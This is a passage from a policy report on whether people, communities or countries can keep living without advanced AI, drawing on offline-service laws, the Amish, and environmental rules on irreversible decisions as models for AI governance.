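Rawls thought that inequalities within a society must benefit its worst-off members, but he did not apply this rule between generations, because it would stop a poor generation from saving for richer successors. Wolf doubts this reasoning, since generations overlap and both can gain from saving. Wolf also imagines the poorest people alive today telling their richer neighbours that the money saved for future generations could have gone to them instead. The neighbours can answer that they are helping people who would otherwise be just as badly off, but this is hard to say of future people with twice our income.

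This is a good reason not to pay for backups by cutting benefits or closing clinics. A government could instead charge the AI suppliers and the agencies that save money by automating, and raise the charge as their savings grow.

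## Whether living without advanced AI must remain possible

A charge on AI suppliers could pay for human staff to stand by in case the systems fail. Some people will want to deal with those staff every day, because they object to AI, distrust it or cannot use it. This section is about advanced AI, meaning systems that do skilled work such as diagnosing illness, teaching or deciding claims, because few people would go to much trouble to avoid something like a spam filter.

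A person, a community or a whole society might want to live without advanced AI. A government could accept one of these claims and reject the others. Letting a patient refuse an AI diagnosis does not commit the government to supporting a village without AI, let alone to keeping the whole country able to give AI up.

| Who gives up AI | What must exist | What could take the option away |
|---|---|---|
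| A person | Staffed counters, professionals who can work unaided, employers willing to hire her | Everyone else assuming that she uses AI |
| A community | Land or another source of income, its own teachers, legal exemptions, freedom for members to leave | Laws written without it in mind, rising land prices |
| A whole society | Enough trained people to run essential services, tested procedures, protection from rivals who keep AI | Military or economic pressure |

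Even when only one person refuses AI, her refusal may require something of others. She can decline to use an AI tutor without burdening anyone, but if she doesn't want AI to read her scan, a radiologist has to read it.

### How people lose a choice that the law still allows

Suppose a benefits office's counter costs £500,000 a year to run, however many people come. With 50,000 visits a year, each visit costs £10. If nine-tenths of the visitors switch to an AI assistant, each remaining visit costs £100. The office then opens the counter only on Tuesdays, so more people stop using it, and at 500 visits the cost is £1,000 each. The office will probably close the counter, even though nobody has banned it.

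Employers can have the same effect without requiring AI. If a translator can finish ten documents a day with AI and four without it, and her agency pays by the document, she loses 60 per cent of her income by refusing to use it. A school may set homework that takes an hour with an AI tutor and three hours without one. The agency and the school are each adapting to what most people do, and a person who refuses AI is disadvantaged by all such adaptations at once.

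Dariusz Kloza, a human rights researcher, wrote in a 2021 post on the Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, that using the internet had gone from an option to a duty in practice. His reason was that people could reach some banking services and apply for some kinds of social assistance only online.

### What a duty to accept cash protects

Cash is a useful precedent because people can only keep using it if shops accept it. Massachusetts has required shops to accept cash since 1978, and New York City passed a similar rule for most shops and restaurants in 2020. In 2024, Norway strengthened consumers' right to pay in cash.

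These rules also depend on people being able to get cash. A Swedish law that took effect in 2021 required the largest banks to let customers withdraw and deposit cash but did not oblige shops to accept it, so people could withdraw cash but have nowhere nearby to spend it.

A German case shows how narrow the protection can be. Two men wanted to pay their public broadcasting fee in cash. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a public body must accept euro notes in principle, but that a state may limit this for good reasons, such as the cost of collecting cash from millions of households. Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2022 that the broadcaster had to make an exception only for people who could not get a bank account. The two men had accounts and simply preferred not to pay electronically, so they lost.

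### Offline services in Brussels and Switzerland

Brussels's 2024 ordinance on digital government lets public bodies offer all their services online, but they must also keep a counter, a telephone line and contact by post. Citizens do not have to give a reason for refusing the digital channel. During the debate on the ordinance, a speaker in the Parlement francophone bruxellois (2024) said that citizens could turn it down at any time, as their right and their choice.

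Several charities and two trade unions challenged its exceptions. One let public bodies replace the three channels with other measures, and another excused them where the burden would be disproportionate. According to the Cour constitutionnelle's *Arrêt n° 126/2025* (2025), the government argued that running all three channels would be unreasonable for some small offices, but that no office could close every offline channel. Belgium's equality body told the court that half of Belgians aged 55 to 74 were digitally vulnerable, so many people needed offline channels rather than simply preferring them.

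The constitutional court upheld the ordinance but read the exceptions narrowly. According to the Cour constitutionnelle's *Communiqué de presse arrêt 126/2025* (2025), a body may replace a non-digital channel only with another that is at least as good, such as travelling officials. It cannot use cost as a reason to offer less.

This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only how people reach an office, not how the office makes decisions. A resident can post a paper form, and an official can then scan it and pass it to an AI system. Someone in Brussels may therefore live entirely offline and still have AI make many of the decisions that affect her life.

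Two Swiss cantons have put a similar right in their constitutions. Geneva's Article 21A protects "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life (Grand Conseil de Genève, *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève*, 2022). Voters approved it in June 2023. In November 2024, Neuchâtel's voters adopted most of Geneva's text by 40,817 votes to 3,789, on a turnout of about a third (Conseil d'État de Neuchâtel, *Votation cantonale*, 2024).

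In the Grand Conseil neuchâtelois' *Intégrité numérique* (2024), the committee that drafted Neuchâtel's version explained that the offline right lets residents deal with a human being in the administration and protects public employees from improper demands outside working hours. The right applies only between the canton and its people, not to private companies. The committee wrote that the decree did not directly cover AI, and some members feared it would give people a false sense of security. The committee also expected no effect on state staffing. That is plausible while the canton still has people at its counters, but it will become less plausible as they retire.

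A year after the vote, members of the canton's parliament were already complaining about gaps. In a question printed in the Grand Conseil neuchâtelois' *Session du Grand Conseil du 20 janvier 2026* (2026), they noted that the local bus company had stopped selling tickets on its buses and was encouraging people to buy them by smartphone. Visitors also needed a smartphone to use the tourist card that gives them free transport. The members asked how many of the 220 services on the canton's online portal were available nowhere else. In *Vie hors ligne*, Anne Bramaud du Boucheron (2025) asked whether lower prices for digital services threatened the offline right. A family short of money can't easily refuse a discount, even if it only passes on what the canton saves.

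Zurich voted on an initiative that went further. Its text, published by the Kantonsrat Zürich, included a right to live offline and a right not to be judged by a machine. The cantonal authorities warned of expensive parallel structures, according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*. In November 2025, 74.61 per cent voted no, Swissinfo reported. A milder counter-proposal without the offline right also failed, with 55.63 per cent against, so the cost of offline services cannot fully explain why voters rejected both.

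### From the internet to AI

No article of the European Convention on Human Rights mentions staying offline, so Kloza looked for recognised rights not to do something. In a 1993 case about having to join an association to work in an occupation, the European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of association includes the freedom not to join. By analogy, perhaps nobody should have to go online to exercise their other rights. But he also found a case that points the other way, in which the former European Commission of Human Rights saw no violation in making pupils wear a school uniform.

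Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk (2025), in *Human Rights and Digital Choice*, base the argument on privacy, personal autonomy, free expression and equality. They argue, for example, that a government that publishes the location of polling stations only online may interfere with offline people's right to receive information. They accept that a person who objects would have to show more than a trivial inconvenience, and that a court would weigh her interest against the savings. They conclude that existing European rights are sufficient and that a new right would be hard to introduce in highly digital societies. Kużelewska and Kloza are more hopeful in their *Series editors' preface* (2025) to a book on the subject. They call non-use "a human right in the making" and suggest that the right might extend to other technologies.

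These are mostly arguments by analogy, and the European Court has not yet decided whether a state may require people to use the internet. They also fit AI imperfectly, because someone can avoid the internet by not going online, but an employer can use AI to sort her application whatever she does.

The law on automated decisions deals with that problem more directly. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Britain loosened its version in 2025. From January 2027, people in California will be able to opt out of some automated decisions about matters such as housing and jobs, but a business can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer. Italy's AI law of 2025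 reserves judicial decisions for human judges, so defendants are protected without having to ask.

As of October 2026, no country appears to legally guarantee a general right to refuse AI. People mostly have a right to have a human involved somewhere in the process, and that person may be reading a summary written by AI. Members of the Grand Conseil, the parliament of the Swiss canton of Neuchâtel, have asked their government what human review it guarantees when algorithms influence a decision, and how the cantonal constitution's protection of digital integrity applies.

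### The Amish exception

The Amish are the best-known example of a community that refuses much modern technology. The US Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned three fathers who had taken their children out of school at 14 and 15, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16. A county court fined each father $5. The fathers argued that high school would draw their children away from the faith, and an expert witness said that compulsory attendance could destroy their community.

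The Supreme Court sided with the families. According to the National Constitution Center's summary, the Court found that their free exercise of religion outweighed the state's interest in one or two more years of school. The Amish had persuaded the Court that their children could still support themselves and fulfil their duties as citizens, since they learned farming and household work from adults.

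The decision is a weak precedent for people who refuse AI. Chief Justice Burger relied on three centuries of Amish religious practice, and wrote that a personal, philosophical rejection of society like Henry David Thoreau's would not qualify. A village founded in 2030 by people who think AI is bad for them would resemble Thoreau more than the Amish. The Court also limited religious exemptions in 1982, when it refused to excuse an Amish employer from paying social security taxes for his workers, though Congress later created an exemption.

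Law is only part of the reason the Amish way of life survives. The Amish number about 400,000, run their own schools and earn money by selling food, furniture and building work to outsiders. Local congregations decide which technologies to accept, and many allow a telephone in a shed but not in the house. The Amish depend on the modern economy for things they cannot do themselves, so they use ordinary hospitals and hire neighbours to drive them.

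A community without AI could do the same, but only if the outside world remained usable without it. If the nearest hospital would treat only patients who had an AI health record, the community would have to accept one, train its own doctors or go without care. Land could be a bigger problem. Suppose a young family needs five years' income to buy a farm. If AI doubles incomes outside the community and land prices double with them, the family will need ten years' income, because its own income hasn't risen. High land prices have already pushed many Amish out of farming.

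### When a whole country gives up AI

A country can abandon a technology that nearly everyone uses. In 2006 most Dutch voters used voting machines. Campaigners then showed that they could tamper with the machines, and by 2009 the Netherlands had gone back to paper ballots and red pencils. Marking and counting paper ballots takes very little skill, and no foreign power gained an advantage from the change.

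Giving up AI would be much harder on both counts. A country that did so would need enough people to run its hospitals, courts and power grid, and would have to hold out against countries that kept AI. If its economy grew by 2 per cent a year and a rival's by 4 per cent, the rival's would roughly double relative to its own within 35 years, and the rival could spend the difference on weapons. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) argues that Japan largely turned away from firearms in the seventeenth century, though historians dispute how far it did so. Japan could not keep out the American warships that arrived in 1853.

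To live without advanced AI, a country might therefore need a defence alliance or a treaty under which its rivals gave up AI too. Its people can do their part to preserve that option, but they cannot create it alone, because whether it is feasible also depends on what other countries do.

### Who should pay for refusal

The principle that a government should be neutral between ways of life gives only limited support to the case for helping people who refuse AI. A council that closes an in-person service counter to save money is not judging people who dislike computers. If neutrality means avoiding every policy that makes one way of life easier than another, no government can achieve it, because roads help drivers and evening buses help people who go out.

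A narrower argument works better. A state that compels people to deal with it ought to give them a way to do so that they can use. This applies to taxes, courts, benefits and voting, and perhaps to health care where the state is the main provider. It doesn't apply to businesses people can avoid, such as shops and cinemas.

Somebody still has to pay for the counter that costs £1,000 a visit. Charging everyone who uses it would be unfair to people who cannot use AI. Taxpayers could reasonably say that people who choose an expensive way of living should pay for it themselves, as yacht owners do, but asking everyone at the counter to prove whether they are unable to use AI or choose not to would be expensive and humiliating. It would be better to make the service cheaper. Ten offices could share one counter, or an official could visit each town once a week, which the Belgian court would accept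 if the service were equally good.

### Children and other people's safety

Adults who refuse AI may also be choosing for their children. In *Yoder*, Justice William Douglas objected that the Court had considered the parents' wishes but not those of the children, only one of whom had testified about her own views. He thought a child kept out of high school might be barred for ever from a more varied world. About 85 per cent of Amish children join the church. If a community without AI kept the same share of its children, the other 15 per cent would have to find work among people who had used AI since they were small.

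This is a good reason to require schooling that would let Amish children leave, including some practice with AI. Anyone who worries about their lost options should also worry about children whose only teacher has been an AI tutor, since they may find it just as hard to join a community that works without AI.

Refusal can also endanger other people. A patient who insists that a human read her scan mostly risks her own health, but a driver who refuses an automated car puts everyone else on the road at risk. If 100,000 human drivers killed ten people a year and the same number of automated cars would kill two, letting 5 per cent of people go on driving would cause 0.4 extra deaths a year, or one every two and a half years. A government might accept that on quiet rural roads and forbid it in cities. American courts are dealing with a similar conflict over vaccines. New York has fined Amish schools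 that admitted unvaccinated children, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider the schools' challenge.

A surgeon who refuses a safer AI tool has a much weaker claim than her patient, because she can stop being a surgeon and the patient is the one who would be hurt.

### Whether successors have a right to AI

In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) worry instead that some people will lack access to AI. They expect companies to ration it through prices, quotas and subscriptions as electricity and network capacity run short. People without access would then fall behind at school and at work. They argue that because developers train their models on knowledge the public produced, the public has a claim to the results, much as it does to library books. Their proposed right would guarantee fair access now and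 limit energy use so that today's users do not harm later generations.

Their forecast of scarcity is shaky. It includes a thought experiment in which 1.47 billion smartphone users each make 60 AI requests a second at peak times, or 88 billion a second in total. At one request per user per minute, the total would be 3,600 times smaller. Training a model of a given ability has also become cheaper, and people can run some open-weight models on their own equipment. Unequal access is a more convincing worry, because companies already charge more for their best models.

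They start from much the same observation as Kloza, that people increasingly need a technology to take part in society. Kloza would keep other ways to take part, while they would give everyone the technology. A government could do both, because a right to use AI wouldn't oblige anyone to use it. But once everyone has free access to AI, officials will find it easier to say that nobody needs staffed counters.

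The two claims conflict more seriously when a whole country wants to give up AI. If access to AI were a constitutional right, even a large majority might be unable to do so. Crowcroft and colleagues' reasoning supports a right to education, health care and a fair chance of a job. AI may be the best way to provide these at present, but putting those rights in the constitution, rather than a right to AI, would protect future generations without committing them to AI.

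### Keeping the means to go back

A full parallel society would have its own schools, clinics, courts and suppliers, none of which ever used AI. Its members would keep skills alive by using them, and everyone else could see how such a life turned out. But it would be very expensive to build, and it might preserve the wrong skills. For example, the Amish skill of farming with horses would be little help to a city whose power grid had failed.

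The more modest duty is to keep the means of recovery, such as trained people, usable records and procedures that staff have practised. In May 2021 criminals locked the computers of Ireland's health service. Staff went back to pen and paper, hospitals cancelled many appointments, and the service took about four months to restore its systems. It could keep treating patients in the meantime because doctors and nurses still knew how to do their jobs.

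A few practised judges could rebuild the courts by training others, just as caseworkers could rebuild an agency by training recruits. How many judges a country must keep depends on how long it could wait. If it would need 2,000 judges and each could train three more every two years, keeping 40 would be enough for a six-year wait, but a two-year wait would require 500.

This duty is easier to defend than a duty to maintain a parallel society, because it benefits the whole population and costs much less. A government would still owe self-supporting communities the exemptions they need, as long as children can leave and the communities do not endanger others. But a reserve that only takes part in drills cannot help a defendant who wants a human judge now.

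The same judges could do both jobs. If 2 per cent of defendants asked for a human judge, their cases would give 40 judges full-time work, and the country would have its reserve without paying anyone to wait. The defendants who asked would probably be older than average and more suspicious of the state, so the courts should also send these judges some cases chosen at random. Otherwise the judges would get little practice in the kinds of case that most defendants face.

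## Environmental law on irreversible commitments as a model for AI

A country that wants to keep 40 practised judges needs somebody to warn it when only 45 are left. Usually nobody has that job. Legislatures and courts have been dealing with irreversible decisions in environmental law for more than fifty years, and five of the rules in that field could serve as models for creating it.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Effect |
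|---|---|---|---|
| US National Environmental Policy Act (1969) | A federal action with significant environmental effects | The agency that wants to act | It must disclose irreversible commitments but may go ahead |
| US Endangered Species Act, section 7(d) (1978) | Consultation about a protected species | The same agency, subject to the courts | It may not rule out safer alternatives before the consultation ends |
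| EU directive on genetically modified organisms (2001) | A company wants to market such an organism | National authorities and the European Commission | Consent lasts up to ten years, with monitoring |
| French law on deep nuclear waste disposal (2006 and 2016) | Building and filling a repository | Parliament, the government and the nuclear safety authority | Successive generations must be able to continue or change course |
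| German climate ruling (2021) | A law that lets people use up most of an emissions budget | The Federal Constitutional Court | The legislature must spread the burden more fairly over time |

### Writing down what will be lost

Under the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (U.S. Congress, text of 2025), or NEPA, each generation has responsibilities as "trustee of the environment for succeeding generations". Congress wrote this fifteen years before Brown Weiss's first article on the planetary trust. It also asked the government to maintain, wherever possible, an environment that supports "diversity and variety of individual choice", which is close to her conservation of options.

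Courts enforce the procedures of the National Environmental Policy Act but not its aims. Buccino recounts in *Our Children's Future* that Senator Henry Jackson's original bill gave everyone an inalienable right to a healthful environment. Congress removed that right before passing the Act.

The main procedure requires a federal agency to publish a detailed statement before it takes a major action with significant environmental effects. The statement must describe reasonably foreseeable effects, compare alternatives and list "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources". The list covered resources of every kind until 2023, when the word "Federal" was added, according to the notes to *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. That limit would matter a great deal for AI, because most of the skills that automation puts at risk belong to people who work for hospitals, companies or local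 governments rather than federal agencies.

The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the American West, explains how "irreversible" differs from "irretrievable" in its *Irreversible and Irretrievable Commitment of Resources*. Digging up gravel is irreversible because future generations cannot use the gravel once it is gone. Letting juniper trees spread over grassland is only irretrievable. The grass that would have grown in the meantime is lost, but clearing the trees would restore the grassland.

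The same document shows how easily the exercise becomes a formality. It lists the forage that cattle eat as an irretrievable commitment, because wildlife can no longer eat it. It also lists a ban on grazing as one, because cattle could have eaten the forage, so the list does not help anyone decide whether to allow grazing.

The most useful precedent for AI concerned a new kind of nuclear reactor. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission was developing breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. The Commission accepted that it had to write an environmental impact statement for each test plant, but not for the whole programme. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the programme needed one too. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that decisions about research would determine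 which technologies were available in 10, 20 or 30 years. Once a technology was commercially feasible, he wrote, the investment in it "acts to compel" its use. This is Collingridge's dilemma of control, and the court responded by requiring a statement early, while the programme could still change.

Wright overestimated how binding the investment would be. The Commission had predicted that by 2000 breeder reactors would have as much generating capacity as the whole country had at the time of the case. Congress stopped funding the first demonstration plant in 1983, and no American utility was running a breeder in 2000. Any impact statement about AI would contain forecasts just as uncertain, so it would need revising every few years.

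According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), federal agencies take over 100,000 actions a year that are subject to the Act, and courts can cancel a decision if the agency skipped the required environmental review. However, Ruple and Race found in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* that opponents had challenged only one in 450 decisions in court.

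Researchers disagree about how much environmental impact statements change what agencies do. Kaiser (2006) examined Forest Service logging plans and found little short-run benefit for the environment, because the agency controlled the process and its decisions reflected what it already preferred. *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* used software to compare draft and final statements on water and energy projects and found no real change of emphasis. Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025) report a larger effect in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*. In 45 of the 108 reviews they studied, the agency changed its plans for reducing the damage and credited public comments for the change. Agencies have some reason to say they listened, but they did make the changes. They adopted a different main proposal much less often. On this evidence,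 disclosure tends to improve the details of a project more than it affects whether the project happens.

### The Supreme Court's ruling in Seven County

In 2025 the Supreme Court made environmental impact statements easier to write and harder to challenge. A group of Utah counties wanted a railway of about 85 miles to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board studied the railway but did not examine in detail the extra drilling and refining it would lead to. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups objected, and an appeals court agreed with them.

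The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), five justices held that courts owe agencies substantial deference about what to study, and that an agency may leave out the effects of projects separate in time or place, even if those effects are foreseeable. Three others agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board had no legal authority to reject the railway over the oil it would carry, and so did not need to study the oil's effects.

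In *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Latham & Watkins review the first year of cases. They report that courts repeatedly deferred to agencies, and that one appeals court thought even more deference was due for the shorter assessments agencies write when they expect no significant effects. In January 2026 the White House's environmental council also finalized its decision to rescind the regulations that had governed how all agencies applied the Act.

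A critic quoted in Mills's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* says agencies now behave as if the Act were meaningless. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* welcomes the ruling on the grounds that lower courts had turned a paperwork duty into a powerful weapon against big projects. Both complaints may be fair. If opponents have no say over the decision itself, they will fight over the paperwork, and judges who want to stop those fights will end up checking very little.

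The ruling is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the Act for AI, because AI often closes options through the decisions people make after adopting it. For example, a health department might buy software to read scans, and five years later hospitals might stop training radiologists. A statement about "the project at hand" would cover the purchase but could leave out the loss of training places. The breeder reactor case might still be decided the same way, because the Atomic Energy Commission also licensed the plants that utilities would later build. A health department that only buys software may have no such authority over hospitals. An AI version of the Act would therefore have to explicitly require officials to consider what other people are likely to give up as a result of a project.

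### A standstill during consultation

The Endangered Species Act goes further than disclosure. In 1978 the Supreme Court halted the nearly complete Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a small fish. The builders had carried on after biologists found the fish, and by the time the case was decided, stopping meant writing off most of the project's cost. Congress then added section 7(d) to the Act to prevent agencies from eliminating a choice by continuing to build, and exempted the dam in 1979.

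A federal agency whose project may harm a protected species must consult the government's wildlife experts. Until the consultation ends, section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act forbids "any irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that would rule out reasonable alternatives, but work that leaves those alternatives open can continue. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act and Habitat Conservation Plans*, the ban also covers companies applying for federal permits.

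The agency makes the first judgment about whether a step is irreversible, which is an obvious weakness. In *Pacific Rivers Council v. Thomas*, a 1996 case in Idaho's federal district court, the Forest Service wanted to let cattle graze near salmon streams before consultation ended, and gave the court its own section 7(d) determination. Judges do sometimes set firm rules, as when a federal appeals court held in 1994 that selling timber always counts as irreversible.

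Conservation researchers Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li examined about 88,000 of these consultations from 2008 to 2015 and found that none had stopped a project or forced extensive changes to it. Half of the formal consultations ended within about two months, so the delay is usually short. These figures do not measure how many alternatives the ban itself kept open.

### Consent that runs out

Under the EU's directive on genetically modified organisms, a company that wants to sell a modified seed must first apply to a national authority and include a risk assessment. If other countries object, the European Food Safety Authority gives an opinion, and the Commission decides after the member states have voted. Consent lasts no more than ten years. The company must monitor the crop and report what it finds, and authorities can restrict the crop if new evidence suggests a risk.

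Time limits have been less effective in practice than the written rules suggest. The EU approved MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, in 1998. The company holding the consent applied to renew it in 2007, and farmers in Spain were still growing the maize in 2025 while the application was pending. The expiry dates discussed earlier for AI rules would also be of no use if the old permission continued until someone decided on its renewal.

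A modified plant can also keep growing after its permission ends. In 2010 researchers in North Dakota found modified oilseed rape growing wild along roadsides, far from any field. The European law deals with this by requiring tests in stages, from the laboratory to small fields and then to the market, with more containment at the beginning. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in a similar way and for a similar reason. Monitoring can detect damage after a crop has spread, but people can prevent that damage only during the earlier stages.

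### A repository that must stay reversible

France plans to bury its most radioactive waste about 500 metres down in clay near the village of Bure, in a project called Cigéo. A 2006 law required the repository to be reversible for at least a hundred years. In 2016 Parliament defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and filling the repository or to reassess earlier choices and change how the waste is managed. This includes being able to take containers out again.

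The project proceeds in stages:

1. The government licenses construction after a safety review and a public inquiry.
2. The operator runs a pilot phase and tests whether it can retrieve containers.
3. Parliament considers the results and sets the conditions for continuing.
4. The operator builds and fills the repository section by section over roughly a century, with a public review of reversibility at least every five years.
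5. Only a new law can authorise final closure.

Andra, the French waste agency, applied for the construction licence in January 2023, and the safety authority finished its main technical review in 2025. The public inquiry and the licence come next, and Andra does not expect to bury any waste before about 2050. There is therefore no record yet of how the law works in operation, but it has already survived a legal challenge. In 2023 France's Constitutional Council held that when Parliament adopts measures that could do serious and lasting environmental harm, it must preserve future generations' freedom of choice. The Council upheld the repository law because of its safeguards.

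The law allows the waste to be retrieved, but each section that the operator fills and seals makes retrieval more expensive, and critics doubt that anyone would pay for it. Germany plans to retrieve about 126,000 drums from Asse, an old salt mine where nobody designed the storage for retrieval, and expects to spend billions of euros. Retrieval under the French approach should at least be cheaper. For AI, the best feature of the French approach is that the operator has to demonstrate retrieval before Parliament lets it continue. A benefits agency could likewise have to process a day's claims by hand before the legislature let it automate more.

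### A budget that one generation can use up

Germany's climate law of 2019 set annual limits on emissions up to 2030 and left later reductions largely undecided. Several young people challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. The court used an estimate that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards, and found that the law would leave less than one billion tonnes for the years after 2030. Germany was then emitting roughly 0.7 billion tonnes a year, so at that rate the remainder would have lasted well under two years.

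The court held in 2021 that this endangered the complainants' freedom. Almost everything people do still involves some emissions, so a government that had nearly exhausted the budget would have to impose drastic restrictions. The legislature therefore had to plan the later reductions in advance. Within months, it raised the 2030 target from 55 to 65 per cent below 1990 levels and moved climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it loosened its enforcement of yearly targets.

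The reasoning closely fits this report's subject because the court objected to the loss of later choices, not only to a warmer climate. But it protected young people who were already alive, and it could calculate the loss from a single number, the tonnes of carbon dioxide that could still be emitted. No comparable figure exists for human skill. A court could apply the reasoning to AI most easily where it could measure what remains, such as the number of qualified radiologists or the electricity a region can supply. The shortage would also have to threaten a constitutional right.

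### Irreversible damage in international law

International law supplies principles more than procedures. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Because of the "or", irreversible damage can justify precaution even if it is not otherwise very serious. The cost-effectiveness requirement leaves room for the objections to waiting discussed earlier. The declaration is not a treaty, and it does not oblige anyone to ban a technology.

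Anstee-Wedderburn concluded in *Giving a Voice to Future Generations* (2014) that intergenerational equity was not a binding principle of international law and that future generations had no enforceable rights. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave the idea more weight in its advisory opinion on climate change. It described present generations as trustees who should pass on dignified living conditions, and said that states should take account of future generations' interests in climate policy. However, it treated intergenerational equity as a guide to interpreting existing obligations. Applying the opinion to AI would still require an obligation to interpret, and there are very few treaties on AI.

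### A draft irreversibility statement

A workable statement for AI could combine NEPA's questions with a clearer account of how people would reverse the decision. The table shows what the statement might contain in three invented cases. A company plans to publish a model's weights, a benefits office plans to close its manual service, and a public computing centre plans to buy 200 megawatts of power for fifteen years at £60 a megawatt-hour.

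| Question | Publishing the weights | Closing the manual service | Signing the power contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could successors no longer choose? | To take the model out of circulation | To have people decide claims | To spend £105 million a year on something else |
| What do people lose if nobody acts? | Access that no owner can withdraw | £10 million a year in savings | A secure supply at a fixed price |
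| When is the last chance to stop? | Just before publication | When the last trained caseworker leaves | At signature, unless there is a break clause |
| What would it cost to reverse? | No sum would be enough | £25 million and two years, if trainers can be found | £263 million after five years |
| Who would bear the harm? | Anyone the model helps to attack, in any country | Claimants who wait for their money | Taxpayers |
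| What is the less binding alternative? | A hosted service for six months, then a decision | Staff decide 5 per cent of claims | Five years at a higher price |
| What should reopen the decision? | A bad test result before release | Judges overturn many automated decisions | The centre uses less than half the power |

The contract shows why the statement should give figures. If the centre closes after five years, it has to resell the power for the other ten. At a resale price of £45, it loses £15 on each of 1.75 million megawatt-hours a year, or about £263 million over the ten years. If a five-year contract cost £66 a megawatt-hour, the centre would pay an extra £53 million over the five years. On these figures, the shorter contract is worth the extra money if the chance of closing after five years is above 20 per cent. Officials could still disagree about that chance, but they would know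 that the choice depends on it.

The second question is included for fairness. Since 2023, US agencies considering no action have had to analyse the environmental harm that inaction could cause. Without a similar question, an AI statement would list every release as a loss and leave out cases where a country could use a published model to refuse a supplier's terms.

The existing guidance would produce a much weaker document. The FAA's *Irreversible and Irretrievable Commitment of Resources*, written for aviation projects, covers the metals or water a building would use up and the destruction of habitats or historic sites. Someone who applied it to the benefits office would describe the steel in the server racks but leave out the caseworkers.

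Each case also calls for a different rule. A weight release needs a standstill until independent testers finish, because it cannot be undone. Closing a service suits the French method of moving in stages and showing at each one that people can still go back. For the power contract, disclosure may be enough, since the main loss is money and a later government can choose to pay it.

NEPA lets a project's sponsor draft the environmental impact statement, but the agency must evaluate it independently and take responsibility for it. The same division of work would suit AI. A developer knows its model best but has an incentive to play down the risks, so a body such as AISI should check what the developer writes.

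### Powers to recall AI systems

If a statement's forecast is wrong, governments may want to withdraw a system that people already use. Their powers to do so vary considerably.

| Law | What authorities can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system | Most duties for these systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028 |
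| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing | Nobody can retrieve weights that people have downloaded |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Order a provider to suspend its service | The rules cover services to the public in China |
| US consumer protection law | Make a company delete models it built with improperly obtained data | The company must have broken the law, and other people's copies survive |
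| California's SB 53 (2025) | Fine large developers that do not publish safety plans or report serious incidents | It contains no power to recall a model |

Recalls work well when the maker still controls the product. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because of faults in its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Owners did not have to bring their cars in, because Tesla could update the software over the internet.

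Legal powers to shut down an AI system work badly when the model's weights are public. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so anyone in Italy could still download and run it. SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, but only the copies under their control.

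A regulator might also hesitate to recall a faulty benefits system if the agency had no fallback, because the payments would stop.

### Obstacles to copying these rules

Environmental officials can often compare a river with its condition before a dam, but there is no agreed baseline for a society's options. The best reply is that the law does not need a perfect baseline. Under NEPA, officials compare a proposal with not going ahead, which they can usually describe reasonably well. For slow losses, a government could record conditions in one year and measure later changes against them. Climate treaties did this with 1990, a fairly arbitrary year that still let everyone see who had cut emissions. The method would work for trained staff and alternative suppliers, but not for anything as broad as freedom in general.

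A harder problem is that many of the decisions are small and private, and nobody has to approve them. Suppose 40 hospitals each train five radiologists a year. A hospital that stops cuts the national total by only 2.5 per cent, and a regulator may have no permit to refuse. But public bodies already have a role in many of these decisions. They fund training places, approve grid connections, buy software and license professions, and they could ask for a statement whenever they do. One statement could cover all 40 hospitals, as the court required for the breeder reactors. This would not cover releases of model weights, for which a government would have to require developers to give notice before publishing. Developers in other countries could ignore that requirement, so it would delay the spread of dangerous models only if the main AI countries adopted it too.

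AI also moves faster than environmental review. US agencies have up to two years to finish a full environmental impact statement and can extend the deadline. In that time, competitors would have published a better model. Congress has let sponsors pay for quicker reviews, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, but charging for speed favours large companies.

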